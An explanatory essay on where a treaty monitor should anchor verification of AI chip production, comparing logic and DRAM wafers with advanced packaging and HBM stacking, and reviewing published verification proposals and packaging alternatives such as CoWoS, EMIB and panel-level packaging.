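# Wafers or packaging: where to anchor verification of AI chip production

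## How an AI chip is made and what a treaty monitor would look for

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor with circuits for the large matrix multiplications that modern AI depends on. Developers train and run their systems on many thousands of these chips at once, so the number of chips they can access limits what they can build. Several groups have drafted international agreements that would restrict the most advanced AI development. Under most of these drafts, governments would declare their chips and a monitor would check the declarations.

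In *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy of such checks, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the job into preventing misuse of chips already under control, bringing every new chip under control, and finding hidden chips. They point out that if control of new chips works, the search for hidden ones becomes a single effort at the start, because no new chips reach hidden sites afterwards.

That is a good reason to watch chip production, but production runs through a long chain of factories, and a monitor has limited staff and access. It has to choose an anchor, the step it will mainly rely on for proof. Records from other steps can serve as a cross-check, an independent test of what a factory declares. The main candidates for the anchor are wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs print processors and memory, and advanced packaging, the later step of joining processors and memory into one closely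 connected unit.

### From wafer to server

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient chip to follow. It was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments from the research organisation Epoch AI. Like all of today's advanced AI chips, it has a processor with stacks of fast memory beside it in one package, as the Washington think tank CSIS (2024) explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

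Production starts with a blank logic wafer, 300 mm across, on which a chip factory (a fab) prints processor circuits layer by layer. Deposition machines lay down a thin film, lithography machines project a pattern onto it, and etching machines cut the pattern in. The fab repeats this cycle for some months. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes the H100's processor, prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can approach such patterns by repeated exposures, a method called DUV multi-patterning. The finished wafer is full of dies, the single chips that a saw later cuts apart. NVIDIA's H100 white paper lists 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 mm². By simple geometry, a little over 60 such dies fit on a wafer. Some will have defects, and the share that works is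 called the yield.

Few companies can make the most advanced logic for AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, put TSMC's share of that market at around 90 percent. They think only two or three plants run the process generation that most AI chips use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of facilities for cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. The two counts probably differ mostly because the first covers one process generation at one company and the second covers every fab near the frontier.

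The memory comes from other factories. A DRAM wafer goes through the same kind of printing, but its dies hold memory cells. For AI chips, the maker also etches fine vertical channels through the silicon and fills them with metal so that signals can pass between dies. It then thins and cuts the wafers and uses bonding tools (machines that place and join dies) to pile the memory dies on a base die, forming a stack of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. NVIDIA lists 80 GB in five stacks for the fastest H100, or 16 GB per stack. With memory dies of 16 gigabits each, that is eight per stack and forty in the finished chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up roughly half of the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

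The processor and memory are then joined on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring. The market research firm Yole Group describes the H100 as a GPU die and several HBM stacks on a silicon interposer, and TechInsights, in *NVIDIA H100 Hopper TSMC CoWoS-S Flip Chip Ball Grid Array*, identifies the package as a form of CoWoS, TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate method. Bonding tools attach the processor die and the memory stacks to a wafer of interposers. Other machines fill the gaps with resin and cut the wafer into pieces. Each piece is mounted on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that carries power and signals to the solder balls underneath. Each H100 package uses one good processor die, five good memory stacks, an interposer and a substrate, and a fault in joining them can ruin all of these parts.

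TSMC dominates this work too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. But the work is more open to other firms than logic fabrication is. Interposer wiring is coarser than a processor's, so fabs with older machines can print it, and several firms make substrates for many kinds of processors. In a 2026 report that NDTV carried, executives described a rush to add capacity at assembly houses, the contract companies that package and test other firms' chips. One unnamed executive said Siliconware Precision Industries, a unit of Taiwan's ASE, is expanding CoWoS work with billions of dollars of Nvidia financing. Powertech is betting on rectangular panels in place of round wafers.

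The word "wafer" can be misleading in this part of the chain. The "CoWoS wafers" column in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a data set on supply, refers to packaging wafers, but a proposal to anchor verification on wafers concerns only logic and DRAM wafers.

Makers test chips on the wafer, after stacking, and in the finished package. The testers come from a few suppliers that serve the whole chip industry. Test results help determine which product a die becomes, since a die with some faulty blocks can still work as a lesser one. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks. NVIDIA activates 132 of them on its SXM5 server module and 114 on a plug-in card, and lists preliminary speeds of 1,000 trillion operations a second (TFLOP/s) for the module and 800 for the card. A great many server makers then mount the modules, commonly eight to a machine.

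Two chips from the same wafer can thus differ by a fifth in computing capacity, and chips of different designs differ far more, so a monitor needs a common unit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, or alternatively as a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is the operation rate times the bit length of the numbers (989 × 16 = 15,824). Epoch AI instead divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, which makes Google's TPUv7 worth about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The two definitions usually give similar results, because most chips run about twice as fast on numbers half as long. Figures from Epoch AI use its own definition, and elsewhere the term has the FP16 and TPP meaning. Both definitions use rated performance and leave out memory, although slow memory can leave a processor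 idle for much of the time.

A wafer count alone is of little use to a monitor, who also needs to know the process and the chip design. Nvidia's previous chip, the A100, has an 826 mm² die, almost the same size as the H100's, but it is made on an older 7 nm process. Nvidia lists it at 312 TFLOP/s, so one H100-equivalent takes more than three A100 dies. A flawless wafer of H100 dies yields a little over 60 H100-equivalents if all the dies go into the faster module, while a flawless wafer of A100 dies yields about 20.

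### Counting declared output and finding hidden output

A monitor of chip production has two tasks. The first is to count output at declared sites, the factories that a government has reported. The monitor has access to these sites and can read records of wafer starts (wafers entering production), inspect lines, and compare dies with packages, but the factory may falsify its records. The second task is to find undeclared sites, where the monitor has no access and must rely on satellite images, purchase records, intelligence and informants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) drew a similar distinction between finished chips at reported locations and those at undeclared ones.

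Testing is useful for counting chips at declared sites but not for finding hidden production. Every working package at a declared site passes through a tester, so a monitor can count them there. But every chip company owns testers, so a monitor would learn almost nothing from finding one in an unknown building. EUV machines are more useful for finding hidden production. Only one company sells them, so a monitor could in principle account for every machine in the world, and a missing one would be a serious warning. But a monitor can't tell how many AI chips a declared fab makes from the number of EUV machines it runs, because the same machines also print processors for phones and laptops.

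Packaging starts with a large advantage over wafers for counting AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. If a government disguised hidden AI production as one percent of the other 88 percent of logic output, it would raise its AI chip output by about 7 percent. Disguising it as one percent of non-AI packaging would add only about a tenth of a percent.

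Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think the problem is manageable because AI chips are easy to distinguish by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiply circuits. But the HBM is attached to the processor only after the wafer leaves the fab, so an inspector at the wafer stage would have to rely on die size, circuit layout or the design files, which fabs guard closely. Inspectors would also have to check yield claims. If a fab started 1,000 wafers of H100 dies and reported a 60 percent yield when the true yield was 70 percent, it would have about 6,000 unrecorded working dies.

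Published judgements favour focusing on wafer production to find hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this barrier to weaken as dangerous AI requires less computing. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert production for years, unless other production methods become viable, which they consider more likely if very capable AI systems help develop them. Both judgements rest on the small number of suppliers, not on tests of whether inspectors or satellites would find a fab that a state was trying to hide.

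### Four yardsticks for a production step

Four questions, put to each step in turn, make wafers and packaging comparable.

1. Can a maker avoid the step? Route substitution means reaching a usable product by another process that avoids the tracked tool or step. The substitute need not be good business. Scher and Thiergart warn against confusing what AI companies do now because it saves money with what a state would be forced to do. A secret programme might accept half the yield and twice the cost.

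2. How few firms or machines perform it? The range runs from one maker of EUV machines through three main HBM suppliers to the many firms that assemble servers. Few suppliers help with both tasks, because a monitor can station people at each of them and ask each for its customer list. But market shares are facts about a particular year. NDTV reported that capital spending on advanced packaging should come near $28 billion in 2026, and money on that scale creates new suppliers.

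3. How visible is the step, and how clearly does it indicate AI chips? The two halves can disagree. An advanced fab is a huge and conspicuous site, but on Epoch AI's figures most of its output has nothing to do with AI. CoWoS lines work almost entirely for AI chips, but a packaging hall looks much like other light industry from above.

4. How long would a hidden replacement take to build? The clock runs from the decision to the first useful output, and includes obtaining machines and learning to reach a tolerable yield. NDTV's report offers a rough figure for packaging in the open. Powertech plans a $400 million joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore, where production could begin in 2028, about two years on. Whether secrecy would double that time or barely change it is hard to say, and the answer depends heavily on how many of the machines are on a watch list.

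The first and last questions are mostly about hidden sites. The third has two halves, one for each task, and packaging does best on this question.

### The argument for anchoring on wafers

The case for wafers starts from the first yardstick. In numbered form it runs as follows.

1. Makers can join processor and memory by several packaging routes. (Engineering claim.)
2. Each route avoids some of the tools or sites that a monitor would track in order to catch the others. (Engineering claim.)
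3. Every route consumes logic wafers and DRAM wafers. (Engineering claim.)
4. A monitor should anchor on a step that no route avoids, provided that hidden production is at least as hard to set up at that step as in packaging. (Judgement about verification.)
5. So the anchor belongs on wafers, with packaging records as a cross-check. (Judgement, which follows from 3 and 4 if the proviso holds.)

People who make this argument tend to leave the fourth premise unstated, though the argument depends mostly on it. Premise 3 alone proves very little. Every route also uses electricity, for example, but nobody proposes to verify an AI treaty by measuring power use at chip plants. A shared step is worth guarding when it is rare and slow to copy, as the fourth premise requires.

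The argument holds only if the packaging routes don't all depend on the same machine or material from a few suppliers, which is a stronger condition than the wording of premise 2 suggests. If they did, a monitor could track that machine or material and keep verification anchored in packaging, even if every route avoided some of the tracked tools. Engineers can settle this by comparing the routes' equipment lists.

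Premise 3 is close to certain, but "wafers" is a broad category. A monitor's controls would apply to wafers from certain processes, and in the strictest version to wafers made with EUV machines. CSIS notes that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made 7 nm chips for Huawei's AI products without EUV, by using DUV multi-patterning. Similarly, a maker could fall back on ordinary DRAM and accept lower bandwidth. This would still use DRAM wafers, but of a kind that goes into every computer. So the objection that premise 2 raises against packaging also applies to wafers. The argument still holds if substitutes at the wafer stage would delay a secret programme or reduce its output much more than substitutes in packaging would.

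Premise 3 also has a timing problem. A company can store finished dies for later packaging (a die bank), and it can store HBM stacks too. If it hides these stocks before an agreement takes effect, it can turn them into working AI chips without starting any new wafers. A scheme anchored on wafers therefore needs an inventory of dies and HBM stacks on the agreement's first day, checked as rigorously as the fabs.

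## What published treaty proposals say about where to monitor

Most published treaty proposals call for monitors to start tracking new AI chips at the factory, but few choose between wafers and packaging. Some would monitor every production step, some would start with the fabs and the machines inside them, and others would rely mostly on intelligence and on monitoring data centres and chip inventories. Monitors could also anchor verification on HBM and packaging, because nearly all of that output goes into AI chips, but none of the proposals clearly advocates this.

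### Watching every step: the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI is a research group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence. Under Article VI, which covers chip production, the member states' technical body would track every new AI chip from production until its installation in a declared data centre, and would check that nobody sets up an unmonitored supply chain. It would monitor the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. In their notes, Scher and colleagues add key inputs such as EUV machines. They do not rank the items, and they leave the exact list and the monitoring methods to an annex for negotiators to write.

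Their main reason is that advanced logic, EUV machines and HBM each have few suppliers, which they think makes the chain fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. They give no supplier count for packaging, which they list only as one of the steps after the fab. They also concede that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

If monitors cannot track a facility, Article VI requires it to stop making AI chips until they can. A monitoring gap at any layer can therefore halt declared production, so the choice of anchor matters mainly for hidden sites, which nobody can order to stop.

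The draft relies heavily on equipment controls to guard against hidden sites. It defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as machines that fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, with examples ranging from lithography and etching to advanced packaging. A member state would need the consent of an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, to sell such a machine, even to another member. Transfers of finished AI chips between members, however, would have a presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip lasts only a few years while a factory produces chips for many, and that a state could join the agreement, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

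This definition gives a bonding tool the same legal status as an EUV machine, but only once someone uses the tool for AI chips. A bonder that assembles phone processors is not covered, and the draft lets members sell each other equipment for other advanced chips without restriction. To close this gap, the annex would have to name packaging tools by type, and a longer list would cover more of the ordinary electronics industry. There may be a similar gap for HBM stacks. The draft defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computation, which hardly describes memory. Read literally, it puts monitors in HBM factories but seems to let one member ship finished stacks to another without authorisation. The annex could fix this too, but a state that wanted to package chips in secret would look for such gaps.

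Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. For thirteen years, it allowed inspections at former missile plants, where monitors could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to monitor, because nobody can tell a chip's function from the outside. If monitoring proved infeasible, they would consider banning all new AI chips. Monitors would still need some access to fabs to confirm that the production lines made only other kinds of chip.

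### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

Hidden production matters more if a small number of chips is enough to break the rules. The MIRI draft lets owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Larger clusters must be at declared sites. A cluster also exceeds the limit if its accelerators have more total memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB), so nobody can stay under it by combining slow processors with a lot of HBM. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a location, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a job together.

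The limit of 16 H100s comes from the draft's limits on training, which prohibit runs above 10^24 operations and require approval above 10^22. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak rate, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in less than twelve days. The limit therefore doesn't affect hobbyists but makes a prohibited run on a single permitted cluster very slow. Scher and colleagues describe 16 as a guess that the technical body might have to lower, perhaps to 8.

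Aerial surveillance could not enforce that limit. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 600 times the limit. Below that size, detection relies increasingly on mandatory reports, sales records, inspections and informants. Chips from a secret production line would not appear in sales records, and a single flawless wafer of H100 dies would yield enough chips for more than three clusters of the permitted size. Enforcing such a low limit therefore depends heavily on production monitoring, whichever production step is monitored.

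### Starting at the fab

Scher took a clearer position on this in an earlier report with Lisa Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025). They would track chips and their supply chain rather than search for secret data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites. Searching might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but otherwise they doubt that a verification scheme could rely mainly on it.

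Scher and Thiergart rank chips above data centres, and would start counting chips at the fab, provided that fabrication "remains a tight bottleneck". They propose registering key facilities, inspecting fabs and monitoring them continuously, and controlling equipment exports so that fewer countries need monitoring. They would also test finished chips, because a state could plant a back door in whatever security features an agreement required. They mention the steps between fab and data centre only in a brief parenthesis about "further development".

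It depends on the same concentration of suppliers. They forecast that tracking could prevent covert production for years as long as no alternative pathway becomes viable, but they don't name the pathways. DUV multi-patterning, a new kind of lithography and a substitute for CoWoS would all count, and a monitor would need to respond differently to each.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and lists failure to track new chip production as one way. Barnett argues that tracking works while production is concentrated, but would become much harder if the supply chain spread out. Barnett thinks a way of making AI chips without giant fabs is unlikely soon, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett also warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile finished chips beforehand,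 much as they might build up a die bank.

In Koopmanschap and Barten's control scheme, monitors track every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, governments refuse transfers out of the scheme, and any fab that monitors cannot track stops production. The scheme is close to the MIRI draft, but Koopmanschap and Barten also consider how each part would hold up as dangerous AI comes to need less computing. They expect only the fab controls to weaken. Even then, they argue, a covert fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so the search for hidden data centres would fail earlier. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment to strengthen the fab controls.

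That weakens an upstream anchor, though slowly. It weakens a packaging anchor at least as much, since a state that needed fewer chips could also manage with a smaller packaging line.

The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they largely share one argument about market structure. Barnett co-wrote the MIRI draft and builds on its rules. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt much of the same draft and treat the resulting scheme as technically sufficient. Their paper and Scher and Thiergart's both cite a 2024 paper on computing power and governance by Girish Sastry and colleagues to show that the supply chain is concentrated.

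### Relying on data centres, inventories and intelligence

Other authors put the main burden further downstream. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, describe six layers of verification. By a layer they mean a set of similar methods that could verify compliance on its own, and none of the six is a production step. Monitors could use:

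- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that record measurements such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The paper does not rank the layers by importance. It recommends using several at once for redundancy, and notes that the three based on people need the least preparation. It draws on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and original analysis of how a state might get around each layer.

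One proposed scheme covers activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. It checks that declarations about chip use are accurate, that the declared uses obey the rules, that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A state that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the scheme is about as strong as the weakest of these four checks.

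Chip production matters mainly for the search for hidden chips. A state that made its own chips in secret could leave out the security features, and nobody would attach monitoring devices to chips unknown to inspectors. Verification would then depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues mention rules on chip manufacturing for a different purpose, as a costly way to slow the growth of computing power if governments need more time to prepare defences. But their weakest-check rule is also a reason to monitor production, since fewer secret chips would leave less for the people-based layers to find.

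Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also concentrate on data centres. They propose special-purpose verification hardware at each site and a shared data centre, trusted by both sides, that could check computations without exposing secrets. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. The design rests on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Two of them matter for chip production, namely that developers can split large training runs among small sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. Under these assumptions, a small hidden stock of chips becomes more dangerous and harder to find by looking for large buildings. Harack and colleagues also hold that strict governance of even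 one part of the AI value chain can be useful, which is an argument for a single well-guarded anchor.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also concerns what people do with declared chips. It expects monitors to know about large clusters, but says violators might have small secret data centres.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) combined factory and data-centre methods before most of these proposals appeared. According to a table by Koopmanschap and Barten, it includes fab inspections, a chip registry, financial intelligence, satellite surveillance and whistleblower protections, but does not track chips from the production line. Of the eight proposals in the table, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include fab inspections. The table has no separate entry for packaging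 or HBM, and it shows whether a proposal contains a measure but not how much the proposal relies on it. The MIRI draft is not marked as including fab inspections although it would monitor fabs, perhaps because it leaves the methods to the annex.

Some data on chip inventories already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a good result without inspectors or subpoenas, but a million chips is a very large remainder when the draft agreement is concerned with quantities as small as sixteen. Knowing who owns a chip is also not the same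 as knowing where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centres located only 15 percent of the total.

### Anchoring on HBM and packaging

None of these authors makes HBM and packaging the anchor, but the facts they present make up much of the case for doing so. Scher and colleagues put HBM production first in their list of places to begin. Koopmanschap and Barten put TSMC's dominance of CoWoS packaging first in their list of bottlenecks. By Epoch AI's figures, a monitor at these steps would see little besides AI products, so it would intrude less on makers of phone and laptop chips.

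The best place to monitor also depends on how a state cheats. A state that builds a whole supply chain in secret has to hide every step, and a monitor needs to find only one, so the odds of detection depend largely on the step that is hardest to hide. This favours monitoring fabs. A state could instead divert dies from a declared fab, for example by understating its yield, and package them at a hidden site without ever needing a secret fab. If inspectors missed the diversion, they could still catch the state through its purchases of HBM or packaging equipment. Monitoring wafer production is therefore strongest against a fully hidden supply chain, while HBM and packaging controls are most valuable against diversion from a declared fab.

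The main objection to monitoring packaging is that producers could switch to another packaging method, and the published proposals barely address it. In their notes on Article VI, Scher and colleagues include packaging without discussing other ways to do it. Scher and Thiergart mention alternative pathways but do not name them. Barnett names fabs, HBM and EUV machines as the bottlenecks, and the only alternative in that discussion concerns fabrication. Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to addressing the objection when they state that CoWoS has no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. They support this with two general sources on the chip supply chain and do not compare packaging methods.

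Even if that statement is correct, it doesn't settle whether the alternative would suit a secret programme. Nvidia needs scale and yield from a supplier, but a secret programme would care whether the alternative worked at all and whether it used machines that a monitor was tracking. Barnett's claim that tracking is easy also depends on few firms being involved, and assembly houses are rushing into advanced packaging. None of these publications from 2025 and 2026 compares the packaging routes to identify which tools they have in common.

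### Designs without tests

A proposal on paper can show that a scheme is coherent. For example, the four checks of Baker and colleagues fit together so that a large violation has to fail at least one of them, unless it is made up of small violations. Supplier counts also show that a monitor would have few enough sites to staff. But neither the design nor the counts show how often the scheme would catch a state that was trying to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their treaty precedents, which they say show that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

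Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, because the likely cheats are governments with billions of dollars to spend. For instance, a prohibited training run might be made to take more than 100 times as long. Applying this standard to chip production would require estimating how many chips a hidden fab or packaging line could make each year and how long it would take to start, and market shares provide neither estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and they consider active concealment under-investigated.

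Koopmanschap and Barten report no detection test for fabs or packaging halls. The closest they describe is for data centres. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found every one in its sample with a power capacity above 10 MW, roughly the size needed for 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. The sample was small, and the result doesn't show how the classifier would do against a state that disguised its buildings, but it gives a rough size below which this method stops working. A similar test for chip production could mix images and purchase records from fabs, packaging halls and ordinary electronics plants, and measure how often analysts told them apart.

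## How far packaging methods can replace one another

A monitor that anchored verification on packaging would most obviously watch the fab lines that print silicon interposers, the plants that run CoWoS, and the bonding tools that place dies on interposers or stack HBM. The case for anchoring on wafers assumes that a chipmaker can avoid some of these and still make a working AI chip. Engineering papers and product documents support this assumption for the interposer lines and CoWoS plants, but only partly for the bonding tools.

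### Joining the processor to its memory

AI chips are hard to package mainly because of their memory traffic. An HBM stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 parallel lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of a talk by SK hynix. An ordinary circuit board can't fit that many wires between two chips, so a packaging method must either use a finer layer of wiring or do without HBM.

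The H100 uses CoWoS-S, the original form of CoWoS, which has a silicon interposer. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper by TSMC engineers, describes two features that matter for the alternatives. The interposer contains through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal-filled channels like those in HBM, and the dies sit on micro-bumps, solder joints spaced 30 to 60 micrometres (µm) apart.

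This method becomes harder to use as packages grow. A lithography machine can expose about 830 mm² at once (the reticle limit), so the fab must stitch together several exposures to print anything larger. TSMC reached about 2,500 mm² by stitching four masks. Hu and colleagues expect stitching errors, slow production and falling yield well beyond that size.

TSMC developed two substitutes. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with a redistribution layer (RDL), copper wiring in polymer. TSMC's product page *CoWoS* dates volume production of CoWoS-R to 2023 and gives a minimum line pitch of 4 µm. The finest silicon wiring that Hu and colleagues describe has a pitch of 1.6 µm, so one RDL layer carries about 40 percent as many wires as a layer of that silicon wiring. Designers can recover some of the loss by adding layers. The assembly house ASE has a similar product with up to twelve layers, according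 to *Advanced Packaging* (2026), an overview by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce.

There is less public evidence that AI accelerators can use RDL interposers. Wallstreetcn's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a July 2026 article on who is competing for CoWoS capacity, reports that Nvidia uses CoWoS-R mainly for Vera, a server CPU. The experiments section of *Chiplets on Wheels* (2024), a review of chip packaging for self-driving cars, describes a test package with one HBM stack and two logic chips on an RDL interposer. RDL interposers can therefore carry HBM, but neither source names an accelerator in mass production that depends on them.

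CoWoS-L uses silicon only where the wiring has to be densest, in small bridges that carry fast signals between neighbouring dies. A moulded layer with coarser wiring carries the other connections. Hu and colleagues built a test package with three processor dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges. It passed standard reliability tests, including 1,500 cycles between −40 and 125 °C. TSMC began volume production in 2024. Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators now use CoWoS-L, according to UDN's *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*, a September 2026 article on TrendForce's research.

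A maker that uses CoWoS-L avoids the large stitched interposer but still needs bridges with fine copper wiring and TSVs. The bridges are small, and their narrowest lines are 0.8 µm wide, which was state of the art around 1990. Too many old fabs could print them for a watch list to be useful.

Intel's EMIB has no interposer because Intel embeds the bridges in the substrate. The company has shipped it in its Sapphire Rapids server CPUs. According to TrendForce's analysis in I-Connect007's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging*, the bridges' small area and limited wiring reduce bandwidth and slightly increase latency. EMIB therefore appeals more to companies designing their own AI chips than to GPU makers.

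A newer version, EMIB-T, adds TSVs to the bridges, and in its article UDN expects Google to adopt it in 2027. The difficulty is now in making the substrate. Trade press reports collected in TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) put package yields near 90 percent, while the substrate maker Unimicron is still working towards an initial substrate yield of about 50 percent.

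Panel-level packaging uses rectangular panels, which waste less area than round wafers and hold more packages. Taiwanese display makers already package power-management and radio chips on panels as large as 620 × 750 mm, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026). They use old display lines whose cost they wrote off long ago.

For AI chips, panels are still at an early stage. TSMC plans pilot production of its version, CoPoS, in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. Powertech aims for mid-2027, with 45 to 90 packages on each panel, according to TrendForce's *Powertech Bets NT$70B on World’s First Panel-Level AI Chip Packaging in 2027* (2026). Powertech's process still connects processor and HBM with silicon bridges and micro-bumps. A maker using panels would therefore not need packaging equipment built for wafers, but would still need bonding tools.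 Monitors might also have to check display factories.

In conventional flip-chip assembly, the usual method for processors, a machine flips the die and solders it directly to an organic substrate. *FoldedHexaTorus* (2025), a paper on links between chips in one package, describes organic substrates as proven, with established suppliers and no reticle limit. But the solder bumps are far apart, which limits bandwidth. *CLIPGen* (2026), a modelling study of such links, uses a bump spacing of about 113 µm on an organic substrate and 25 µm on a silicon interposer. The organic substrate therefore fits about a twentieth as many connections in the same area.

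Organic substrates can be an acceptable replacement for silicon interposers in links between processor dies. In the *CLIPGen* model, they use less energy per bit than interposers at distances beyond about 10 mm, because their thicker wires have lower resistance. At 25 mm they use about half as much.

An HBM stack needs more connections than an organic substrate can fit beneath it. SK hynix lists 16,148 micro-bumps on the base of an HBM4 stack measuring 12.8 × 11 mm, according to ServeTheHome. At the organic substrate's spacing, the whole underside has room for only about 11,000. In practice, a flip-chip maker would have to use other memory outside the package instead of HBM, as Nvidia does in its GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card.

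Wafer-scale integration builds a single unit the size of a whole wafer. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey, describes one form, in which a silicon wafer replaces the organic substrate and carries many closely spaced dies. According to *An Analysis of Various Design Pathways Towards Multi-Terabit Photonic On-Interposer Interconnects* (2023), the yield of such a wafer can exceed 90 percent only if it holds just wiring and no transistors.

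The American company Cerebras sells the other form, a single processor that fills an entire wafer and keeps its working memory on the same silicon. It needs neither an interposer nor HBM. But each processor uses a whole advanced logic wafer, and its on-wafer memory is small for its computing power.

| Route | What a maker avoids | What it still needs | Cost | Shipped product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
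| Silicon interposer (CoWoS-S) | Nothing (the baseline) | Interposer fab line, micro-bump bonders, HBM | Yield falls as the interposer grows | Nvidia H100 |
| Organic or RDL interposer (CoWoS-R) | Silicon interposer line | Micro-bump bonders, HBM, coarser lithography | About 40% as many wires per layer | Nvidia Vera (a server CPU) |
| Embedded silicon bridge (CoWoS-L, EMIB) | Large stitched interposer | Small bridge dies, micro-bump bonders, HBM; for EMIB, a difficult substrate | Some bandwidth and latency with EMIB | Nvidia and AMD accelerators (CoWoS-L); Intel Sapphire Rapids (EMIB) |
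| Panel-level packaging | Wafer-format packaging equipment | Micro-bump bonders, bridges, HBM | Panels warp; yield for AI chips unproven | Power and radio chips; AI chips due in 2027–28 |
| Conventional flip-chip | Interposer, micro-bump bonders and, in practice, HBM | Ordinary flip-chip bonders, other memory | About a twentieth of the connections per area | Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 |
| Wafer-scale processor | Interposer, micro-bump bonders, HBM | One advanced logic wafer per processor, custom assembly | Little memory for its computing power | Cerebras processors |

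All the packaging methods that use HBM also use micro-bumps, so the case for anchoring verification in packaging depends on how scarce micro-bump bonding tools are.

### Stacking the memory

HBM makers can also choose between stacking methods, though switching may not avoid the tracked tool. In thermocompression bonding with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), a bonding tool presses each DRAM die onto the stack, and heat melts a film that glues the dies together. Samsung and Micron use this method, according to TrendForce.

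SK hynix adopted a different method in 2019, mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). The company says it melts the bumps of the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with liquid epoxy. It reports 36 percent better heat dissipation than in its previous generation. According to ServeTheHome's notes on the 2026 talk, MR-MUF conducts heat less well than TC-NCF, but the reporter was typing live and may have swapped the two.

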